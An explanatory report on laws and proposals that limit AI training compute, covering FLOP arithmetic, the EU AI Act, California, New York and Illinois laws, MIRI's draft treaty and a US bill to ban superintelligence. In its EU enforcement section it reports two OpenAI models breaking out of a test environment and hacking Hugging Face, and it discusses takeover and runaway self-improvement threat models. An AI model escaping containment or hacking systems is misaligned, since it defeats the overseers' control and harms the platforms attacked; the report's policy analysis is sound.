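# Limits on the Computing Power and Duration of AI Training and Use

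## What does a limit on compute or duration restrict?

"Compute" is short for computing power, the arithmetic that computers perform to build or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The most capable systems need enormous amounts of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, estimates that the compute used to train notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million over the thirteen years to early 2024, doubling about every six months. Lawmakers and researchers have since tried to write rules based on compute. Some rules only require developers to report or test very large models. Others, most of them still proposals, would forbid developers to build such models or would slow their development.

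### Training, inference and the machines for both

A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that fixed formulas combine with an input to produce an output. During training, software feeds data to the model, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. In the first large stage, pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers train the same model further on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce attempts at a task similar to those that scored well.

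Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a company may run many copies of the model around the clock for millions of people.

Developers also spend compute on work that doesn't end up in a finished model. They test methods in small runs and use AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) to do part of the research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of one developer's compute: 64% for research that improves capabilities, 19% for serving customers, and most of the rest split among safeguards, other research and idle machines.

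A limit on training alone may leave much unrestricted, because extra inference can substitute for training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate inference, illustrates this with hypothetical figures. A capability might take 10^26 operations of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it samples many answers or reasons at greater length. The paper lists no existing compute-threshold regime that imposes a duty on inference.

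AI models are trained and run on AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations in parallel. Analysts often convert amounts of other hardware into "H100-equivalents", using Nvidia's H100 chip as the standard. A cluster is a group of chips that works as a single system, usually inside one data centre.

### Total work, speed and time

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the total number of calculations that go into a model. FLOP/s is the number of calculations a machine does each second. The two units differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's older A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

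Time connects the rate to the total. In an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials set out a formula with which developers may estimate training compute from their hardware:

total compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

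A cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilisation performs about 10^25 FLOP. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, so the cluster's peak is 9.89 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it performs 3.96 × 10^18 operations each second, and 30 days contain 2.59 million seconds.

The formula also works on published records. The European Commission used it to estimate 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a language model whose model card listed 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, assuming 50% utilisation. Another method needs no hardware records. For many language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments in the training text). This gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

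Very different clusters can reach the same total, as these round figures show:

| H100-equivalents | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Time at 40% utilisation | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^18 | 300 days | 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 30 days | 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 3 days | 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 365 days | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 30 days | 10^26 |

A rule that limits only total compute, peak speed or duration leaves the developer free to change the others. If a law caps the total at 10^25 FLOP, a developer with 100,000 chips can still reach that total in three days. If the law instead caps peak speed at 10^19 FLOP/s, the 100,000-chip cluster becomes illegal, but a developer with 10,000 chips can train for a year and use twelve times the 10^25 FLOP total. A limit of 30 days per run prevents that year-long run but doesn't stop a developer from buying more chips. Speed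 and duration limits do bound the total when a law imposes both, since 10^19 FLOP/s for 30 days cannot exceed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at full utilisation. Within those limits, engineers who raise utilisation from 40% to 50% gain a quarter more compute from the same chips in the same time.

### Five kinds of limit

Drafters have found five places to put a limit.

- A limit on total compute forbids training a model with more than a stated number of FLOP. Example: the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP.
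- A limit on speed forbids computing faster than a stated number of FLOP/s. Example: *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, lists one ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s and another of 10^20.
- A limit on duration restricts how long, or in what period, a developer may train or run a system. Example: Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer as their simplest option a temporary pause on improving frontier models, the most capable of the day.
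- A research compute cap limits the share of a developer's compute that may go to improving frontier AI. Example: Larsen and Dean estimate the effect of a cap at 15%.
- A waiting period forbids a stated use of a model until some time after its training ends. Example: the AI company Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*.

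A research compute cap limits research to a fraction of the developer's compute, so the amount it allows grows with the developer's stock of chips. A company that cuts research from 64% of its compute to 15% can use as much compute for research as before once it owns a little over four times as many chips. A waiting period limits none of the factors in the formula. The developer may train with any number of chips for any length of time, and the rule restricts only what the model does in the days or months after training.

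Similar terms can refer to different restrictions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legislated "speed limits" on how quickly AI may improve AI, not on computing speed in FLOP/s. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh notes. This delay restricts when training may start, whereas a waiting period after training restricts use.

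### Caps and trigger thresholds

A law can use a figure such as 10^25 FLOP as a compute cap, beyond which training is illegal, or as a trigger threshold, beyond which a developer may continue if it performs certain duties. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a trigger, so it does not stop a company from training a model with ten times as much compute. According to Heim and Koessler, a company whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

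Some proposals ban training above one limit and regulate it above a lower one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leaves smaller training runs unrestricted. *How to Catch a GPU* calls the upper limit "strict" and the lower one "regulated", and its regulated category includes licensing as well as monitoring. Licensing fits that category badly, because if an authority can refuse a licence, the rule is a ban for any developer it refuses.

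A compute figure can also decide whom a limit covers. Senator Josh Becker introduced California's Senate Bill 27 in December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that its research compute cap and waiting period would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP would remain legal, but it would meet one of the two conditions for coming under the cap and waiting period.

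The effect of a badly chosen threshold depends on whether it triggers requirements or caps what developers may build. A trigger set too low makes developers of harmless models do unnecessary paperwork and testing, while a cap set too low bans those models. If a cap is set too high, developers can build a dangerous model, and no one will examine it unless another rule applies.

### Why drafters use compute when capability is the concern

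The people who draft these rules worry about what a model can do, such as help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon, or act outside human control. But testers can measure a model's abilities only once it exists, and by then the developer already has what a limit on capability was meant to prevent. Compute can be estimated before training, because the developer knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how many days. Heim and Koessler concede that risk estimates and capability tests track danger more closely than compute does, but they still prefer compute for a first screening because regulators need a measure that is cheap and available early.

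Compute also has the advantage of being physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share. A large cluster is hard to hide because it contains thousands of chips and uses a great deal of electricity. A government can block access to chips, as the United States does with its export controls on China, and engineers can count them and measure their speed. A small number of companies dominate the steps of chip production, so there are few places to monitor. Price also limits who can buy chips in large numbers. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and at that rate the 10,000 chips in the worked example cost around $300 million.

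Sastry and colleagues also write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", but they were optimistic about verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

Control over chips is useful only if capability depends on compute. Scaling laws are one piece of evidence that it does. They show that a model's error on its training objective falls predictably as developers train with more compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked for the same pattern in test results. It related the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, to each model's training compute,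 developer and release date. With developer and date held constant, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%.

Compute is a good guide to which models will lead the field but a rather poor one to how smaller models rank. Mertens and colleagues attributed 88% of the score of the best recent model in their data, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to compute. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even among models from the same developer, those near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much out of each operation as those near the bottom. This is a problem for a cap set well below the compute used for leading models, because developers under the cap have a lot of room to make up for limited compute with skill.

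Some specialist models are very capable even though they took relatively little compute to train. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A limit low enough to cover a dangerous specialist model trained with so little compute would also cover many harmless ones. Methods also improve, so the same number of operations produces more capable models each year.

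Heim and Koessler argue for trigger thresholds, with compute serving as an "initial filter" to identify which models regulators should examine. They think the amount of compute alone should not generally determine what a developer must then do. They would accept precautionary measures based on compute, provided regulators can lift them if the model turns out to be safe.

Scher and colleagues agree that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they argue for a low cap for that reason. Their proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. They believe that a model much smarter than people could cause human extinction, which would leave a regulator who had set the cap too high no chance to correct it. For a reader who doubts that premise, the usefulness of compute as a measure is a weak argument for a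 cap, because a threshold that only triggers further requirements uses the same measure without banning any training.

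## Do current laws limit training compute, or only attach duties to it?

The main laws that use a training-compute figure are the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. All four use the figure as a threshold that triggers duties. None caps the compute used to train a model or limits how long a training run may last or how long a model may stay in use. The closest thing to an exception is a rule in New York and Illinois that bars large developers from working on a frontier model until they have filed a disclosure form.

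| Law | Trigger | Start date | Main duties above the trigger | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each release, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million |
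| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | January 2027 | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure form | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The European Union

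According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page as it stood on 27 July 2026, the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which means roughly that it matches the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Under Article 52, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also put a model below that threshold in the category because of what the model can do.

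Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it out of date. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that does not require legislators to reopen the AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April, experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The July text of the Act, which includes the year's amendments, keeps the threshold at 10^25.

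The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since that day, according to the Yicai article *EU AI Regulation Enters the "Substantive Enforcement" Phase* (Gao, 2026), its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures, impose fines and require a company to take a model off the market. The power to remove a model depends on the risks the office finds in it and doesn't cover training. A company that withdraws a model from the European market may continue training it elsewhere.

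It is too early to tell how the office will use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

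### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws define a frontier model in almost the same words, as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run it intends to take past that figure, so some duties can apply before the model crosses it.

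Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Under California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, such a company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally every three months or so. A smaller company that trains an equally large model only has to publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. The fines in the table apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above 10^26 operations and break its reporting duties without risking those fines.

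The state laws could indirectly enforce a limit that a company sets for itself, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. For example, a company's framework might commit it to stop training if a model passes a certain test of hacking ability. If the company continues anyway, the state's attorney general can seek a fine. But the company can rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California has no power under SB 53 to require the stricter version.

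New York's law changed substantially before it was due to take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The first version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the first version also covered some smaller models if a developer had spent at least $5 million on "distilling" them, which means transferring abilities to them from a frontier model. The amended law replaces the spending test with a revenue test and has no separate rule for distillation. Legislators also dropped a clause that would have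 forbidden a large developer to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The amended law does contain one prohibition on development. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people. It doesn't have to mention chips, planned compute or test results, and the law gives the regulator no grounds for rejecting a company because its model is too large or too dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

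Illinois copied the filing rule, with yearly renewal. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) singles out its audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has followed its framework and published the required reports. It doesn't require the auditor to measure how much compute went into a model. The fines in the table come from the version the Illinois Senate passed.

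California's procedure for keeping its definitions current is weaker than the EU's. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change the compute threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this. SB 27, which would cap research compute, is still a bill.

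### Earlier American rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, to report the cluster's location and total computing power. Neither threshold prohibited building larger models or clusters. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

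The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, came closer to a prohibition. It required a licence, which the government could refuse, to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But companies in the United States could still train models of any size. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework.

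California legislators also passed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Like the first version of New York's law, it would have forbidden the release of a model above the threshold if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither of these abandoned clauses would have made a model illegal just because of its training compute, since both also required a judgement about risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that Chinese policy circles have discussed compute thresholds too, but it mentions no Chinese cap.

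### How many models will pass the thresholds?

A fixed trigger applies to more models every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many. When they wrote in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. Their forecasts for the end of 2028 were:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% interval |
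|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They started with the total compute the world uses for AI. One source suggested that it would grow 3.4-fold a year, while the historical trend in training compute was 6.3-fold. They weighted the lower figure three times as heavily, which gives about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

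The forecast then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total, so each tenfold band of sizes contains about the same number of models. For example, models between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP shared about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023, enough for twelve models of 10^25 FLOP each. The last input was the share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest model. This share mostly lay between 10% and 50% in past years, and the forecast drew its values at random from a range to reflect the uncertainty.

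Under this pattern, more of the bands lie above 10^25 as the largest model grows, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. A threshold set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would instead rise with the leading models, and Kumar and Manning expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

The forecast is probably too low for smaller models, because it relies on a database of notable ones. But the AI Act does not cover models released only outside the EU, so some models in the count would not come under it. For the total to rise from 30 models to 165 by the end of 2028, an average of about 37 a year would have to pass the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. That expectation gives no reason to think the forecast was too high.

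A small evaluation unit would have a lot of work with 165 models. A cap at 10^25 FLOP would have made it illegal to train any of them, including the 30 that existed in April 2025.

### What would turn a trigger into a cap?

The simplest change would be to prohibit training above the compute threshold. The ban would have to apply before a developer reached the threshold, since a ban that applied only to finished models would come too late. The state laws already contain suitable wording, because they define a frontier developer partly by how much compute it intends to use. Legislators would also have to decide what happens when a developer stops just short of the limit and later wants to fine-tune the model, since a cap would make the extra training illegal. Some of the bills to ban superintelligence would introduce prohibitions, but none has passed.

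Legislators could instead require approval before training. New York and Illinois already require a large developer to file something before it develops a frontier model. To turn this filing into a licence, legislators would have to make developers describe the planned run, define what counts as a safe plan, and let the regulator refuse permission. New York's regulator probably couldn't do this on its own, because its explicit power to add requirements is for reporting and publication.

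A cap would also require notice before a run starts, and an official or court able to order the operator to shut it down within hours or days. Most of the documents that these laws require arrive when a company releases a model or after something has gone wrong. The AI Act requires earlier notice, as a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. But 100,000 H100s can perform that many operations in about three days, so the notice could legally arrive after the run had finished.

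A limit on training compute would need much higher penalties than those in the state laws. A fine of $1 million is 1% of the $100 million in computing costs that the first version of New York's law used to define a large developer. A company that expected to earn billions from a larger model could treat such a fine as part of the price of training it. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be harder to ignore, since it would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover. The company could still pay the fine and keep the model, unless the law also let a court order it to delete the model or stop using it.

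## Which proposals would ban training above a fixed amount of compute?

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties and laws that would cap training compute, but no country has adopted one. The lowest cap, 10^24 FLOP, is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a cap a thousand times higher. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI.

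*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) has the same ceiling as Aguirre's plan and would require licences from 10^25 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets the ceiling at 10^25 FLOP and would build limits into the chips. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had earlier drafted a treaty whose main provision was a worldwide ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute.

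The last column of this table gives the time that 100,000 H100s would need to reach each cap at 40% utilisation.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Main rule below the cap | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Tracking of chips and their users | 3 days |
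| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | Licences from 10^25 | 290 days |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Reports from 10^25, licences according to capability | 290 days |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run at around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a 10^27 FLOP run would cost about a billion dollars. So the lowest cap would restrict small start-ups, while the highest would restrict only the few companies that can spend that much on one model.

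### How the MIRI draft would work

The first article of MIRI's draft treaty forbids superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before training, so the draft creates a legal presumption that any developer who breaks the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

The presumption matters because, according to MIRI's *Summary*, other countries could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facility.

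Suppose a company in Texas wants to train a model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold but above 10^22 FLOP, where the approval procedure starts. Before training begins, the US government must report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's international staff. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The staff examine the data under supervision, and a log records their access. They can refuse the run if the company doesn't give them enough access. They also approve in advance a set of small changes that engineers may make during training, and the company must report each change it makes.

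Inspectors from the United States and China then come to the data centre. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse or demand changes. The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on the technical body's permitted list, which would cover methods that existed before the treaty took effect. A newer algorithm would suggest that someone had broken the treaty's separate ban on research into better methods. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices.

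During training, the technical body can monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order the company to pause until the body considers the run safe. The order can also cover a class of similar runs.

In effect, this is a licensing system that gives the United States and China a veto each. Apart from the list of techniques, the article on training sets no test that inspectors must apply. Either government could block a harmless model from the other country for commercial reasons, and a German or Brazilian developer would need approval from both. The draft has a procedure for disputes, but the council that may arbitrate them initially consists of those same two countries. Scher and colleagues also admit that verification could leak sensitive information, which is a serious concern when a company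 has to show its code and data to a rival power.

Developers need no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach that amount, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident.

The draft sets a different limit for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are free to download. No treaty could recover every copy, so the draft lets people keep using these models. It treats any further training of an existing model as post-training and bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Developers could still adapt an existing model to a new task within that limit.

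The technical body may grant exemptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, but either the United States or China can veto the exemption.

The technical body can propose a new threshold, but either of the same two governments can veto it. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. MIRI adds that the body may test new models in secret to help it decide where the thresholds should be, and that the parties would review the whole agreement every three years.

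A deadlock would favour the government that wanted the looser limit. As training methods improve, the thresholds have to fall to keep excluding the same capabilities, and a single veto would block any reduction. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to reduce this problem, but it would have to work very well for a fixed threshold to remain adequate for decades.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI's main reason for a low cap is uncertainty about how much compute a dangerous model needs. Scaling laws can't remove this uncertainty, because researchers would still have to work out what level of error corresponds to a dangerous ability. Those laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI compares continuing to scale to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right decision is to brake.

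The drafters therefore based their cap on existing models. In 2025 they judged that the best of these were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerned them, but might be close. They noted that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A cap at the level of the leading models would have left little margin for error, so they set it well below that level. It is a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and a fifth of that used for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

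These fractions overstate the margin. MIRI expected a treaty to take one to two years to come into effect, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2026 would match a 2025 model trained with 3 × 10^24, and one trained with 10^24 in 2027 would match a 2025 model trained with 9 × 10^24, more than twice the figure for DeepSeek-R1. MIRI thinks the recent trend is faster. A treaty with this cap that came into effect in late 2027 would probably allow new models more capable than its drafters had in mind when they chose the cap.

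MIRI calls the number a gamble. The treaty would work only if nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data available when it takes effect. Illegal research would also have to never make 10^22 FLOP enough, since nobody would monitor training runs below that amount. Even then, someone with a large hidden cluster could break the limits.

The draft concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues believed that existing models were safe enough to keep using, another assumption that looks weaker now than it did in 2025. They accept that governments must also control inference if a model can already cause catastrophic harm when people run it, or can automate much of AI development. The sponsors of an American bill said in September 2026 that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’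 ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The draft offers some protection, because data centres would have to show that their chips were not doing prohibited research. But that protection depends on inspectors being able to distinguish a model doing AI research from one writing ordinary software, which is harder than checking the size of a training run.

### Why the caps differ a thousandfold

Aguirre set his proposed cap above the compute used to train any model that existed in March 2025, and he presents it as a starting value that governments could adjust. He wants the cap to prevent a runaway, in which AI improves itself until it is far beyond human control. He concedes that a compute limit would have to be "quite low" to stop AI that is merely powerful enough to disrupt society.

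Aguirre relies on other rules for AI of that kind. If a system combined high capability, generality and autonomy, everyone responsible for it would be liable for the harm it caused, even if they had not been careless. Regulators would issue licences in tiers based on capability, and developers would have to give quantitative safety guarantees before building a system in the highest tier. Courts could also order a company to stop dangerous training. Because of these other rules, the cap is a backstop and can be high without making the whole plan lax.

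MIRI doesn't believe that regulators could run such a system safely, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue human goals. Its cap therefore has to rule out dangerous models with only the research ban to support it, which explains much of the difference between the two numbers. A reader who trusts regulators to tell safe AI systems from dangerous ones has good reason to prefer Aguirre's plan, which would leave far more useful AI legal.

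The proposals also make different demands on inspectors. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips working on a run of 10^24. This favors a higher cap, but MIRI gives it little weight and accepts that inspectors would have to look for clusters only slightly larger than 16 H100s. Aguirre pairs his cap with a limit on computing speed. He wants the limits to burden only a handful of large companies and would enforce them partly through security features in the chips.

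Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP left developers plenty of room in 2025, but it may already affect the leading ones. Two models had passed 10^26 FLOP by April 2025. If the compute used to train leading models doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so the largest training runs would reach the cap around the end of 2026.

There is also some evidence that this cap is too high to stop AI from speeding up its own development. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If Anthropic trained those models with less than 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's cap would have allowed all of them. A doubled pace is still far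 from runaway progress, but his cap is meant to keep this kind of early acceleration from going further.

### Oversight without a cap

A treaty can also use a high compute threshold without banning training above it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional treaty". Above the threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and decision-making. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

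This treaty would allow a company to train a model with 10^28 FLOP if it satisfied the auditors, whereas MIRI's draft would ban a run of 10^25 FLOP regardless of any audit, unless the technical body granted an exemption.

The disagreement is about whether auditors can recognise danger in time. If they can, the conditional treaty is clearly better, because it stops dangerous models and allows the rest. MIRI doubts that they can, arguing that test results are a poor guide to what a model does in the real world and that testers often fail to bring out everything a model can do. This is a strong objection to relying on audits alone, but it also applies to part of MIRI's own plan. The power to pause runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is useful only if the people monitoring them can tell that something is wrong.

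### The bills to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would ban systems according to what they can do. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no compute figure and gives two definitions of superintelligence. One is AI that matches or exceeds human mental performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

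The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason, in an article hostile to the bill, reports that it lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors have said that today's models can do both. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the systems that leading companies use now. That conclusion follows from the wording Reason quotes, although the sponsors may see outlawing those systems as a reason for the bill.

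MIRI's draft is more lenient towards existing models, since it lets people keep them. It also gives developers clearer warning. An engineer can calculate before training whether a run will exceed 10^24 FLOP, but may discover only afterwards that a model can automate research, which would make it illegal to possess under the bill. The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

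A ban based on capability has an important advantage over a compute cap, because better methods don't weaken it. If a model can automate AI research, the bill forbids it whether the developer used 10^23 or 10^27 operations to train it. Drafters can also combine the two approaches. MIRI's proposal would define and ban superintelligence, and treat a violation of the compute limits as an attempt to build it.

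The bill would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Sanders and Casar's summary says the pause would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause has no fixed length, so a slow start at the agency would prolong it. The summary doesn't explain which development counts as "advanced". A compute threshold would be one way to decide, and would let companies know in advance whether the pause applied to them.

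Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Reason points out that the existing bill uses this term only once and does not define it. A narrower bill would need a definition, because AI companies already use AI in their work and courts would have to know how much of its help the law allows.

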